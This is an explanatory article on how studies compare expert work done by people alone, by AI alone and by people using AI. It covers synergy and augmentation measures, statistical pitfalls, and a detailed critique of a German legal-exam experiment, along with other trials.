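# Comparing expert work done by people, by AI, and by people using AI

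## The three kinds of work and what comparing them measures

Studies that compare expert work by people and by artificial intelligence (AI) give both the same professional task and have specialists grade the results. Researchers in law, medicine and business have run many such studies since large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, became able to write whole legal opinions, diagnoses and reports. The studies are usually meant to help organisations learn whether a task is done best by their staff alone, by an AI system, or by staff using one.

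Unaided human work is what a person produces without generative AI, though usually with the normal reference books, databases and search. AI-alone work is what an AI system produces from the task text, with no person editing or choosing the result. Co-created work is what a person hands in after using an AI system in any part of producing it. An experiment has one arm, or condition, for each kind of work it includes.

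### One case, three authors

A standard exercise in German contract law can serve as an example of these tasks. The lawyer Dymke tells it roughly this way in *Fälle*. A man attending his first wine auction, in Trier, sees an old acquaintance and raises a hand to greet him. Under the auction's rules a raised hand is a bid, and the auctioneer awards him an expensive bottle. The question is whether he must pay.

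In the unaided arm, a lawyer answers with the Civil Code, a commentary and a legal database. In the AI-alone arm, a model receives the facts and the question and returns a finished solution. In the co-created arm, lawyers may use a chatbot in different ways. One may have it draft everything and then correct the draft, another may write first and ask it to look for gaps, and a third may ask it a single question and ignore the reply. All three count as co-created work, so the average for this arm combines results from different ways of working.

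The seller can claim the price only if there is a contract, and a contract needs an offer. A reasonable observer would have taken the raised hand as an offer, but the man had no idea that he was declaring anything. Dymke's *Rechtsgeschäftslehre* compares German jurists' two solutions to this problem. Under the will theory, the gesture has no legal effect, by analogy with the Code's rule on statements not meant seriously. Under the declaration theory, the offer stands because the auctioneer could only understand the gesture as one, but the man may rescind for mistake. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took the declaration view in a 1984 ruling. The teaching text *Skriptum zum Zivilrecht I* applies that ruling to the auction, with the result that a valid contract exists until the man rescinds it, because he was careless and the auctioneer could not have known of his mistake.

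A legal answer might end, "He may therefore escape the price on either theory." A grader who checks only that line learns very little about the quality of the solution. This is typical of expert professional work, which is usually long and has more than one defensible answer. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a German experiment covering all three kinds of work, people had two hours for each exam-style case. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* that two opposing answers can both be good if each meets the standards of the discipline. Peers therefore have to judge the work, so the study had sixteen contracts professors choose between anonymised answers. Some legal questions, such as whether a statute exists, have a single right answer. Answers to these are easier to mark but are weaker evidence of professional skill.

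### Substitution, augmentation and synergy

Suppose graders score every solution from 0 to 100. Let H be the average score of unaided human work, A the average for work by AI alone, and C the average for co-created work. We can then answer three questions by taking the differences between these averages.

Substitution = A − H

Augmentation = C − H

Synergy = C − max(H, A)

Substitution is the change in quality if the AI system takes over the task. Augmentation is the change if people keep the task and gain the AI system as a tool. Synergy is the difference in quality between co-created work and the work of whichever did better alone, people or AI. The definitions of augmentation and synergy follow *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a pooled analysis of 106 experiments. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and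 colleagues (2025) call synergy "complementary team performance", a level that neither partner can reach alone, and many papers call it "complementarity".

Here is an invented result for the legal exercise, next to two real ones that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss. The real tasks are quick classifications, very different from writing a legal opinion, but a single team ran both, using the same design and an AI that was equally accurate on each. Scores for the real tasks are percentages of correct answers.

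| Task | H | A | C | Substitution | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal exercise (invented) | 60 | 72 | 70 | +12 | +10 | −2 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +18 | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying bird images | 81 | 73 | 90 | −8 | +9 | +9 |

In the invented case a headline could truthfully announce that AI makes lawyers ten points better. Another could announce, just as truthfully, that lawyers make the AI two points worse. A little algebra connects the two:

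Synergy = Augmentation − max(0, Substitution)

With the numbers above, the identity gives 10 − 12 = −2. Models improve every few months, and a new one can make a finding about synergy out of date while the finding about augmentation still holds. If a new model raises A from 72 to 80 and the people using it still hand in work worth 70, augmentation stays at +10 but synergy drops from −2 to −10.

Which difference matters depends on what the organisation is allowed to do. If it may send out AI text that no person has read, a synergy of −2 is a reason to do so, at least on quality. If a qualified lawyer must sign the opinion, AI-alone work is not an option and the +10 is the relevant number. Vaccaro and colleagues concede the same point for settings where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

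Positive synergy also doesn't prove that the work is good. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that the usual definition is purely relative and ignores both the size of the gain and the resources it requires. Exam scores of 20 for a person, 22 for an AI and 25 for the person using the AI give a synergy of +3, even if all three are failing scores. A one-point gain that takes a lawyer five extra hours also counts as synergy.

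### Choosing the better author task by task

The better average is a fairly lenient standard, because the AI can meet it while doing worse than people on some tasks. Suppose the invented scores of 60 for people and 72 for the AI are averages over two tasks. On the wine auction, people average 80 and the AI averages 60. On the other task, people average 40 and the AI averages 84.

| | Wine auction | Second case | Average |
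|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| AI-alone | 60 | 84 | 72 |
| Better author for each task | 80 | 84 | 82 |

An office that gave the auction to a person and the second case to the AI would score 82 without any collaboration. Co-created work, at 70, is two points below the better average and twelve below this division of labour. Averaging the better score on each task always gives at least the higher of the two averages, and the gap widens as the strengths of people and AI diverge. The formal model in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) splits each side's error into an overall average and a deviation for each type of case. Combining the two helps when those deviations differ widely, and it can help even when both sides do worse on the same type of case.

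To reach 82, somebody has to know beforehand who will do better on each task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measures how hard that is. On 952 test items, the majority vote of the human participants was right 49.9% of the time and the AI 68.9%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 77.8%, which is 8.9 percentage points above the AI alone. The actual rule for combining the two scored 69.3%, a gain of only 0.4 points.

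In long written work, a person using AI can do better than the perfect chooser, though it is hard. A lawyer may take the model's treatment of the second theory, add a fact missing from it, and finish with a text better than either draft. There is much less room to improve on both answers this way when the output is a yes or no.

### Who works in which arm

These differences mean little if the people in one arm were better lawyers to begin with, so researchers assign people or tasks to the arms at random. The arms may still differ at the start, but only by chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large such chance differences are likely to be.

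In a between-person design, each person works in only one arm. This keeps the arms separate, but differences in ability between people add a great deal of noise. In a within-person design, each person works in both arms, so a strong lawyer raises both averages, which removes much of that noise from the comparison. But nobody can solve the wine auction twice without the first attempt helping the second, so each person has to receive different tasks in different arms, with tasks paired to arms at random.

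*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a classroom game in which 69 participants decided how much stock to order. Each played three product histories, one in each of three working modes, with histories randomly assigned to modes. People scored 0.466 in normalised profit with only a conventional algorithm's advice, and 0.534 with advice from an LLM that had received the algorithm's output. That LLM alone scored 0.482, so synergy was +0.052.

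Even so, no participant handled the same history both with and without the LLM, so individual gains aren't visible, and the averages can mislead. Suppose an AI scores 60, and half the people in a group score 50 alone while the other half score 70. When they can use the AI, the weaker half copies it and scores 60, and the stronger half ignores it and still scores 70. H is then 60, A is 60 and C is 65, so synergy is +5, even though nobody using the AI scored higher than both their own solo score and the AI's score.

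Baek and colleagues deal with this by proving a lower limit on the share of people who beat both. In its simplest form, the proof uses a score at least as high as the AI's. If 50% of people exceed that score with the AI and only 20% exceed it without, then at least 30% must exceed it with the AI but not alone. Those people did better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone. The estimated lower limit was between 30% and 60% in the experiment, depending on the product history, and is correctly zero in the imaginary group.

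### How sure the numbers are

A measured difference of ten points could have been eight or thirteen with other participants. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true difference in 95 of 100 repetitions. If each arm has thirty people and scores have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points, the interval around an augmentation of +10 runs from about +2 to +18. Because the interval excludes zero, the difference counts as statistically significant. If the same thirty people worked in both arms, and people who did well in one tended to do well in the other (a correlation of 0.6), the interval would shrink to about +5 to +15, with half as many participants.

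Because the AI-alone arm contains no people, its uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and from variation in a model's answers to the same task. One output per task gives a poor estimate of the model's average on that task, and even three hundred outputs on two tasks are weak evidence of how it would do on a third. Similarly, ten solutions by one lawyer carry less information than ten solutions by ten lawyers, so an analysis that treats one lawyer's solutions as independent will produce a confidence interval that is too narrow.

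To compare studies with different scales, researchers divide the difference by the spread of the scores. The usual version of this standardised mean difference is Hedges' g:

g = k × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the averages of the two arms, s is the standard deviation within the arms, pooled across both, and k is a correction for small samples, roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9) for N people in total. Small samples tend to understate the standard deviation, and dividing by too small a number makes the effect look too large. Without k, the formula gives Cohen's d. If the averages differ by 10 and s is 15, d is 0.67. The corrected value, g, is 0.66 with thirty people per arm (k = 0.99) and 0.60 with five (k = 0.90).

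By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, put average augmentation at 0.53 and average synergy at −0.35. This measure divides the gain by the spread of participants' scores, so a larger effect size may only mean a more uniform group, which is a weakness that matters for expert work. If the participants range from first-year students to senior partners and their scores have a spread of 25, a ten-point gain gives an effect size of 0.4. Among near-equals with a spread of 10, the same gain gives 1.0.

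### When "no difference" means the same quality

In the invented example, synergy is −2. With thirty solutions in the AI-alone arm as well, and the same spread, its 95% interval runs from about −10 to +6. Although the interval includes zero, the data do not show that lawyers using AI performed as well as the AI. They are compatible with a loss of nine points, which could be the gap between two exam grades, and also with a gain of five. A non-significant result often means only that the study was small. In Nagl and colleagues' study, for example, graders who did not know the origin of the texts marked fifteen unaided and fifteen co-created solutions. The co-created solutions scored 13.6 points higher, with an interval from −1.2 to +29.5. Calling that "no effect" would be wrong, because the interval includes gains of almost thirty points.

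To establish that two kinds of work are equivalent, researchers must first say how large a difference they would ignore. Suppose they choose five points. They then run two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests the hypothesis that the true difference is −5 or lower, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is +5 or higher. If the researchers reject both, they conclude that the difference is between −5 and +5 and that the two kinds of work are equivalent for the chosen purpose. With each test at the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5.

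In the invented example, the 90% interval for synergy is about −8.4 to +4.4. It extends below the equivalence band, so the study has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. For an estimate of −2 to pass the equivalence test, the study would need about 136 solutions per arm instead of thirty. Nagl and colleagues did find equivalence with such a test, using scores from the LLM that marked all the solutions. Co-created solutions averaged 65.7 points and those of four leading commercial models averaged 65.8. The one-sided limits on the difference were −3.4 and +3.3, inside a band of ±5.

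The width of the band is a professional judgement, and a researcher who sets it after seeing the data can make almost any results count as equivalent. Five points in the German experiment correspond to about 0.9 of a grade point on an 18-point scale, which seems defensible for exam work, but a client might not accept the same gap in a contract. A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the band. In a very large study, an interval from −3 to −1 would show a real difference that is too small to matter under a five-point band.

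### A hidden handicap for synergy

Noise in the scores biases measured synergy downward, because the formula subtracts the larger of the two solo scores. Suppose that unaided, AI-alone and co-created work all have a true average score of 70, so that true synergy is zero. Suppose also that chance makes each solo arm come out at either 67 or 73, with equal odds. Of the four equally likely pairs, three include at least one 73 and the fourth has 67 for both, so the larger score averages (73 + 73 + 73 + 67) / 4 = 71.5. The study therefore overstates the better solo performer by 1.5 points, although each arm taken separately is right on average. Co-created work has only one score, which averages 70, so measured synergy averages −1.5.

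The more realistic case of thirty solutions per arm and a spread of 15 also gives a bias of about 1.5 points. With ten solutions per arm, the bias is 2.7 points. It is largest when people and AI are equally good, because chance then decides which of them looks better, and it nearly disappears when one is far ahead. If the true solo averages are 60 for people and 72 for AI, the AI will score higher in nearly every repetition of the thirty-solution study, so there is almost no bias to correct. Results deserve less trust when a study is small and people and AI are evenly matched, or when it tries many AI models and takes the top scorer as the baseline, because each additional model adds another chance of a lucky result.

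One remedy is to use separate data, such as a pilot, to decide which solo author is better, and then measure synergy against that author only. Another is to avoid taking the maximum. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) treats synergy as two conditions that must both hold, that the combination beats the AI and that it beats the human. A study can report C − A and C − H separately, each with its own interval, and claim synergy only if both are clearly above zero. Neither difference has the bias. Synergy is still hard to establish when people and AI perform about equally well, but the separate results let a reader see why.

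### What a study with two arms can settle

Many experiments have only two of the three arms. Salinas and colleagues compared professors' answers with AI answers and found that the professors, judging blind, preferred the AI's in about 75% of the pairs, where 50% would mean parity. This result is about substituting AI for professors. The experiment didn't test how professors would do when using AI, so it doesn't show that they should use AI to write their answers.

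The more common pair is unaided and co-created work, which measures augmentation. Such a study can show that lawyers write better memos with a chatbot, but not that the lawyers contributed anything, because the chatbot alone might have scored higher still. It can sometimes rule out synergy but can't confirm it. The better solo score is at least as high as the unaided score, so synergy can't exceed augmentation. If people do worse with the AI than without it, synergy is therefore negative, whatever the AI would have scored alone. A study with only AI-alone and co-created work can show whether a person improves on the AI's output, but not whether that person would have done as well without the AI.

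The AI-alone arm usually costs the least to run, and researchers omit it most often. Vaccaro and colleagues drew the 1,955 effect sizes in *AutoAnalysis* from 420 papers, and only 171 of those effect sizes come with a measurement of the AI working alone.

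## A three-way experiment in German law

Nagl and colleagues compared people alone, AI systems alone and people using AI on the same fifteen German legal cases. The study comes from the TUM Legal Tech Group at the Technical University of Munich, which develops legal AI with courts and ministries. Its main product is BenGER, a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. BenGER contains 596 exam-style cases and 531 short questions that require a yes or no with reasons. People worked on only fifteen of the cases, so all the study's findings about people are based on those.

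### The four steps of a case solution

A German law exam typically sets out facts and asks what claims the people involved have, or what crimes they have committed. Students answer in *Gutachtenstil*, or appraisal style. They start from a hypothesis, test it and state the result at the end, whereas a court states its result first and then gives the reasons.

*Übersicht*, a teaching sheet by Kunovic, Wache and Degen from the University of Freiburg, illustrates the method with a simple case. A hates B and punches him on the head, leaving him with a painful open wound. Has A committed bodily harm under section 223 of the Criminal Code? The solution starts with the hypothesis that A may have committed bodily harm by punching B. It then takes each doubtful requirement of the offence, such as physical mistreatment, through four steps.

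| Step | In the example | Points in BenGER |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis (*Obersatz*) | A would have to have physically mistreated B. | 20 |
| Definition | Mistreatment is improper treatment that impairs a person's wellbeing or physical integrity more than slightly. | 15 |
| Application (*Subsumtion*) | The punch opened a wound on B's head and caused pain, so it impaired both. | 25 |
| Result (*Ergebnis*) | A physically mistreated B. | 20 |

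The writer repeats the steps for the next doubtful requirement and finally answers the opening hypothesis in matching words. The study's rubric, a written list of grading criteria, adds up to 100 points, including ten for following the method throughout and ten for organisation, language and correct citation. A solution that reaches the right result by bad reasoning can therefore lose most of its marks, while one that reaches a different result but argues it well can still do well.

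Part of the skill is knowing when to write out all four steps. Kunovic and colleagues tell students not to dwell on whether B is "another person", as the statute requires, because nobody could doubt it. Whether cutting off someone's hair counts as physical mistreatment is a harder question, so a good solution works through the steps in full. BenGER's rubric has ten points for this sense of proportion, and the table counts them under application.

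### The people, the cases and the machines

The fifteen new cases came from civil, criminal and public law. They were still unpublished when the AI systems answered, so the models probably had not seen them in training. The 33 participants rated their own legal expertise. Five had no legal training, fourteen were law students, seven had finished their studies but were neither practising nor in practical training, and seven were trainees in the two-year stage between the two state exams. None described themselves as a fully qualified lawyer, so the unaided arm consisted mostly of people at or near exam level.

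For each case, the researchers randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI and gave them two hours. In the co-created arm, participants could use any AI tool however they liked. Participants in either arm could decline a case, which causes problems later.

The AI-alone arm had twelve systems. Four were leading commercial models, which the researchers call the closed flagship tier: Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI. Two were cheaper commercial models, and six were open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each system answered each case once, without a legal database or search results. Opus took an average of 73 seconds and cost an average of 15 US cents per case.

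All twelve received the same long German prompt. It included instructions to use the appraisal style, concentrate on the difficult points and keep the easy ones short, as well as guidance on citing statutes and dealing with scholarly disputes. Much of this overlaps with the rubric. A participant would probably have got a less well-directed draft from a one-line request to the same model, so the prompt may have given the AI-alone arm a small advantage.

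Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded all the solutions. On a sample of thirty texts from the two human arms, its scores correlated at 0.76 with the average scores of three human graders who did not know where the texts came from.

### What the scores show about using AI

| Who produced the work | Solutions | Average score | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People unaided | 65 | 50.0 | 52% |
| People using AI | 155 | 65.7 | 88% |
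| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 69.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 68.3 | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 66.6 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 58.9 | 73% |
| Two cheaper commercial models | 30 | 61.1 | 80% |
| Six open-weight models | 90 | 46.2 | 37% |

Augmentation is 65.7 − 50.0 = 15.7 points, with a 95% interval from 9.6 to 22.4. The average unaided solution only just reached the pass mark of 50. Nearly half of the unaided solutions failed, compared with about one in eight of those written with AI.

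Co-created solutions earned an average grade of 8.5 on the German 18-point scale and unaided ones 4.7, a difference of 3.8 points. Nagl and colleagues state a smaller gain of about 2.8 points, which is 15.7% of 18. But the official scale is uneven, because a candidate needs 50 raw points to earn the first four grade points and the other fourteen lie between 50 and 97.

The gain is also large relative to the spread of scores. The published intervals imply a standard deviation of about 14 points within each arm, so the effect size is about 1.1. However, this estimate treats each solution as an independent observation. The group also included laypeople, so the estimate does not show how much an experienced lawyer would gain.

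Twenty-three people handed in work in both arms. Comparing each person's results across the two arms gives a gain of 13.1 points, with an interval from 8.2 to 18.0.

The gain appears in all three areas of law.

| Area | Unaided | Co-created | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil law | 49.1 | 62.9 | 13.8 | 5.6 to 21.6 |
| Criminal law | 50.8 | 63.9 | 13.1 | 8.1 to 18.6 |
| Public law | 50.2 | 70.4 | 20.2 | 12.2 to 28.6 |

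The table is better evidence that no single area of law produced the overall result than that AI helps most in public law. The three intervals overlap a good deal, and they are too narrow because they treat several solutions by one person as independent. Nagl and colleagues neither planned nor tested a comparison between areas.

The gain measured by the machine grader might reflect that grader's biases, so human graders re-marked part of the work. For every case, the researchers picked one unaided and one co-created solution, each by the participant whose expertise was closest to the middle of that arm. This kept an unusually strong or weak participant from deciding the comparison. The human graders, marking blind, measured a gain of 13.6 points, which is close to the machine's figure, but the interval includes zero. The thirty solutions came from only ten people in one arm and eleven in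 the other, so even a large effect would be hard to confirm.

### How many people were in the analysis

The interval of 9.6 to 22.4 comes from a bootstrap, a method in which a computer repeatedly redraws the data at random and recalculates the gap each time. The interval runs from 11.3 to 20.0 if the computer redraws single solutions, and from 11.1 to 20.6 if it redraws whole cases, keeping all the solutions to a case together. Nagl and colleagues chose to redraw participants, which gives the widest and most cautious interval of the three, because one person's solutions tend to resemble each other.

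The paper's table lists 56 participants for this analysis, although the experiment had 33. The analysis probably treated all 33 people in the co-created arm and the 23 in the unaided arm as separate individuals (33 + 23 = 56), which would count everyone who worked both ways twice.

The double counting is less damaging than it sounds, because it has probably made the interval too wide. If strong writers do well in both arms, a redraw that includes the same writer in both raises both averages and changes the gap little. The gap varies more when a redraw treats one person's results in the two arms as if they came from different people. The within-person interval is about three points narrower, which fits this explanation. Every version of the interval stays well above zero, so the finding that AI raised scores doesn't depend on which one is used.

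### Whether co-created work matched the leading AI systems

The equivalence test showed that people using AI scored within five points of the closed flagship tier. The test is sound, but there is a problem with what went into the tier's average of 65.8.

One of the four models in that average, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was much weaker than the others. It scored 58.9, below the better of the two cheaper models. The other three average 68.1, which is 2.4 points above the co-created work. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a 90% range for the co-created work of about 6 points below those three models to 1 point above them. That range extends outside the five-point band, so the study would not show equivalence without Sonnet. Leaving Sonnet out after seeing the scores is reasonable, because it was also the weakest of the four on the benchmark's 581 other exam-style cases, which no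 participant worked on. It finished seven points behind the next model there.

The band is also wider than it looks. Five raw points equal 0.9 of a grade point if the 18 grades are spread evenly over the scale, but above the pass mark they equal about one and a half grade points, a difference a law student would notice.

Claude Opus 4.7 was the best solo performer, with 69.3, which gives a synergy of 65.7 − 69.3 = −3.6. That estimate is probably too low, because the top score among twelve systems probably reflects some luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a fairer baseline because it scored highest on the 581 other cases, with an average of 61.7. It scored 68.3 on the fifteen cases, so synergy against it is −2.6, with a rough 95% interval from −11 to +6.

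The results don't suggest that people using AI did better than the best AI alone, but they are consistent with a small advantage. With only one answer to each of fifteen cases, a single system's average is too uncertain to show whether there was a difference of two or three points.

Two features of the design may have favored the co-created arm. People could decline a case they didn't like, while every AI system had to answer all fifteen. A limit on output length also cut off two of Gemini's fifteen answers, which can only have lowered its average. A law firm using the same model would presumably have asked it to continue.

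The human graders also marked fifteen AI solutions. Their marks give a very different result, but the AI average includes two models that someone who wanted a legal opinion would hardly have chosen. The researchers drew the AI solutions in rotation from all three groups of systems, including weak ones, and four of the fifteen came from the open-weight models Llama 4 and Qwen3-235B, whose texts averaged 19.9 and 25.5. With these included, AI-alone work averaged 52.1, compared with 50.7 for unaided work and 65.4 for co-created work, so synergy would be a large +13.3. These averages include marks from the people who wrote the cases, who knew where each text came from.

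Only six of the fifteen texts came from the flagship tier. Their average score of 65.5 is almost the same as that of the co-created texts. This is consistent with the machine's grading, but six texts are too few to confirm it. Human graders gave the two texts by Gemini an average of 76.2 and the one by Sonnet 53.8, so replacing a single text could have changed the overall average by several points.

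### What the participants added

Even an exact tie between the two arms would not show what the people contributed, because Nagl and colleagues did not record which AI tools participants used. Some participants may have handed in a leading model's draft almost unchanged, while others may have improved a much weaker free chatbot's answer by ten points. Either approach could produce a score near 65.7, but only the second would show the participant's skill.

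The spread of the scores doesn't help to tell these apart. Co-created solutions varied nearly as much as unaided ones, but pure copying could have produced a similar spread, because even a single AI system's scores varied from case to case, with a standard deviation between 8 and 18 points.

The AI systems' failures suggest where a person might have helped. Six of the sixty flagship solutions were long but shallow, earning at most half marks for applying the law to the facts and for depth on the main problems. No flagship solution argued from the wrong legal rules, but ten of the ninety open-weight solutions did. A student who knows what the examiner is looking for could plausibly cut an overlong draft and deepen its central argument. Spotting that a well-organised solution rests on the wrong statute takes more knowledge, and a layperson would have had little chance of doing so. It is unclear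 whether participants did either, because the study has no record of the drafts they started from.

### The skipped cases

Participants handed in 155 co-created solutions but only 65 unaided ones, and ten of the 33 handed in no unaided work. Nagl and colleagues attribute the imbalance to skipping. They argue that less experienced people were more likely to skip a case when they had to solve it alone, which left a more expert group in the unaided arm. They therefore call the gap of 15.7 points a lower bound on what a participant gains from AI.

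The breakdown by expertise supports only part of this. It counts 228 submissions, including eight that participants cancelled without writing a solution.

| Self-rated level | People | Unaided | Co-created | Co-created per unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No legal training | 5 | 5 | 28 | 5.6 |
| Law students | 14 | 41 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Graduates | 7 | 10 | 38 | 3.8 |
| Legal trainees | 7 | 16 | 30 | 1.9 |

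Laypeople avoided unaided work the most, which must have raised the unaided average. But graduates also avoided it much more than students did. Students wrote 57% of the unaided submissions and 38% of the co-created ones, while graduates and trainees together wrote 36% of the unaided submissions and 44% of the co-created ones. If people who have finished their studies write better solutions than students, this imbalance makes the advantage of co-created work look too large. The counts don't show which of these two opposing effects is stronger.

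The within-person comparison is a more direct test. If the unaided arm had an unusually able group, comparing people with themselves should give a bigger gain than comparing the two arms. The gain was smaller, at 13.1 points for the 23 people whose gain the study could measure, compared with 15.7 between the arms. The difference of 2.6 points could easily be chance, since the within-person interval reaches 18.0, but it doesn't support the claim that 15.7 is a lower bound.

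The researchers' view still has some support. The ten people who wrote nothing unaided might have gained more than the rest, particularly any laypeople among them, who would have had to solve a case in a field they had never studied. The eight cancelled submissions also support it. Seven were unaided, and Nagl and colleagues left all eight out of the averages. If each had counted as a zero, the unaided average would be 45.1 and the co-created one 65.3, a gap of about 20 points. Counting a cancelled submission as a zero is harsh, since the person may only have run out of time or interest, but leaving it out is lenient.

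The within-person gain is also imperfect, because people may have accepted harder or easier cases with a chatbot than without one. Someone who declined the hardest cases when unaided but accepted hard ones with a chatbot would have an inflated unaided average and an understated gain. The 13.1 points are the best available estimate for people willing to work both ways, but the true gain for all 33 could be higher or lower.

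## Making the three conditions comparable

Most of the open questions about the German experiment concern the conditions people worked under. Participants could turn down cases and choose their own AI tools, and nobody recorded which tools they chose. Flaws like these usually bias a result in a predictable direction, depending on which average they distort.

| A flaw that lowers | Substitution (A − H) | Augmentation (C − H) | Synergy |
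|---|---|---|---|
| H, unaided work | too high | too high | too high if people beat the AI alone |
| A, AI-alone work | too low | no change | too high if the AI beats people alone |
| C, co-created work | no change | too low | too low |

A flaw that raises a score has the opposite effect. Many of the controls below come from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts 33 rules from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow all 33 are better.

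### Who represents unaided human work

A study that recruits students for work a client would give to a specialist will have a low H. Its augmentation will probably be too high, both because H is low and because AI may help students more than it would help specialists. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier experiments tend to find that AI helps less experienced workers more.

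Which people to compare with AI depends on the question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That makes sense for judging whether an AI system has reached a general human level, but a law firm couldn't use it to decide whether AI can replace its lawyers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. Readers need at least these details to know what "human performance" means in a given study.

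In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) took unusual care over their human baseline. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks in which the person or model being tested decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes the code. The 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks. Before they started, the study paid each of them for 4 to 16 hours of reading and a short literature review, during which they had only a rough description of the problem. Without this preparation, an expert's score would partly have reflected how recently they had read up on the subject.

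Experts and models had the same coding agent, 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip, and 120 hours overall. The experts could use AI for programming but not to design experiments or interpret results, so they worked unaided on the skill the benchmark measures.

At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the baseline. They averaged each model's scores over six runs per task. Comparing the best human attempt with the average model run favours the humans. If experts average 60 points on a task with a standard deviation of 15, the best of three will score about 73 on average. A model that averages 70 would fall three points below that baseline, although it scores ten points above the typical expert.

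The experts' best attempt is a reasonable baseline for asking whether AI has overtaken top specialists. Their average is more useful to an organisation that has to give the work to whichever expert is free. Claude Opus 5.5 beat even the best attempt. The best experts needed 2.3 times as much computing to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

### Pay, time and sources

People on a flat fee may stop when their work seems good enough, which lowers H. Access to a new tool can also make people try harder, so part of the measured augmentation may come from motivation. The *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommend logging effort and reporting results with and without an adjustment for time.

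People working alone and people using AI need the same time limit, or at least an accurate record of time spent. Otherwise people using AI may look faster because they did less work, or slower because they did more. In Becker and colleagues' study, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of expected work when they could use AI, though the difference could be due to chance.

Giving people and models equal time can still mean spending very different amounts on them. An expert attempt in TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, including salary, and a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. With equal dollar budgets, the AI would get about 32 runs for each expert attempt, and probably a higher A.

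People and models should also have the same instructions, answer format and external tools, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends. If a model can search the web and a lawyer has no database, the lawyer is at a disadvantage that has little to do with legal skill.

### AI use in the unaided arm

Secret AI use raises H and makes AI's benefit look smaller than it is. Becker and colleagues looked for it in a trial run by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. Sixteen experienced software developers completed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Screen recordings showed AI use in three of the 54 labelled tasks where it was forbidden, and at least one case appeared to be an accident.

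Some AI use is hard to keep out of the unaided condition. The METR trial banned chatbots and code completion based on language models, but it allowed search engines, which sometimes use AI. Suppose AI adds ten points to the score of a legal opinion, and half the unaided lawyers get half that benefit from AI answers above their search results. The average unaided score, H, rises by 2.5 points, so the study reports a gain of 7.5 points instead of ten.

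Banning search altogether would understate what lawyers can do without AI, because they normally search. A search tool with AI answers switched off lets them search as usual without getting help from AI, and researchers can check screen recordings to see whether participants used only that tool.

### Being offered AI and using it

People in the co-created arm may not use the AI. In the METR trial, developers did not prompt a model in 16.4% of the labelled recordings where they could have. A study then has two effects to report, the effect of having access to AI and the effect of using it, and they can differ greatly.

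In a hypothetical study, lawyers are randomly assigned to two large groups. One group works unaided and the other may use a chatbot. In both groups, 60% of the lawyers would use the chatbot if allowed, and the other 40% are stronger lawyers who would ignore it.

| Type of lawyer | Share | Average score unaided | Average score when offered AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use AI | 60% | 55 | 65 |
| Would ignore AI | 40% | 70 | 70 |
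| Whole group | 100% | 61 | 67 |

The effect of offering AI is 67 − 61 = 6 points. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect. The effect of using it is ten points, for the lawyers who do. A researcher can't see who in the unaided group would have used AI, but can recover the ten points from the group averages:

Effect of use = effect of offer / (share using AI when offered − share using AI in the unaided arm)

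Here the formula gives 6 / (0.6 − 0) = 10. If 10% of the unaided group secretly used AI and gained the same ten points, the effect of the offer would fall from six points to five, and the formula would still give 5 / (0.6 − 0.1) = 10. The formula assumes that the offer changes nothing for people who ignore it, and that nobody uses AI only when told not to.

Comparing users with non-users inside the group that had access gives a misleading estimate of AI's effect, because the people who chose to use it were weaker to begin with. AI raised their scores by ten points, but they still scored 65 while non-users scored 70, so it would appear that AI lowered scores by five points.

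A firm deciding whether to buy licences should look at the six-point effect of the offer, because some of its staff will ignore the software too. A lawyer deciding whether to open the chatbot cares more about the ten-point effect of use. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend the effect of the offer as the main result and the effect of use as an additional check, because the effect of the offer compares complete randomised groups.

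Non-users can also distort synergy. If the AI alone scores 68 on both the users' and the non-users' cases, the whole group's score of 67 gives a synergy of −1, but the lawyers who used the AI scored 65, three points below the AI alone.

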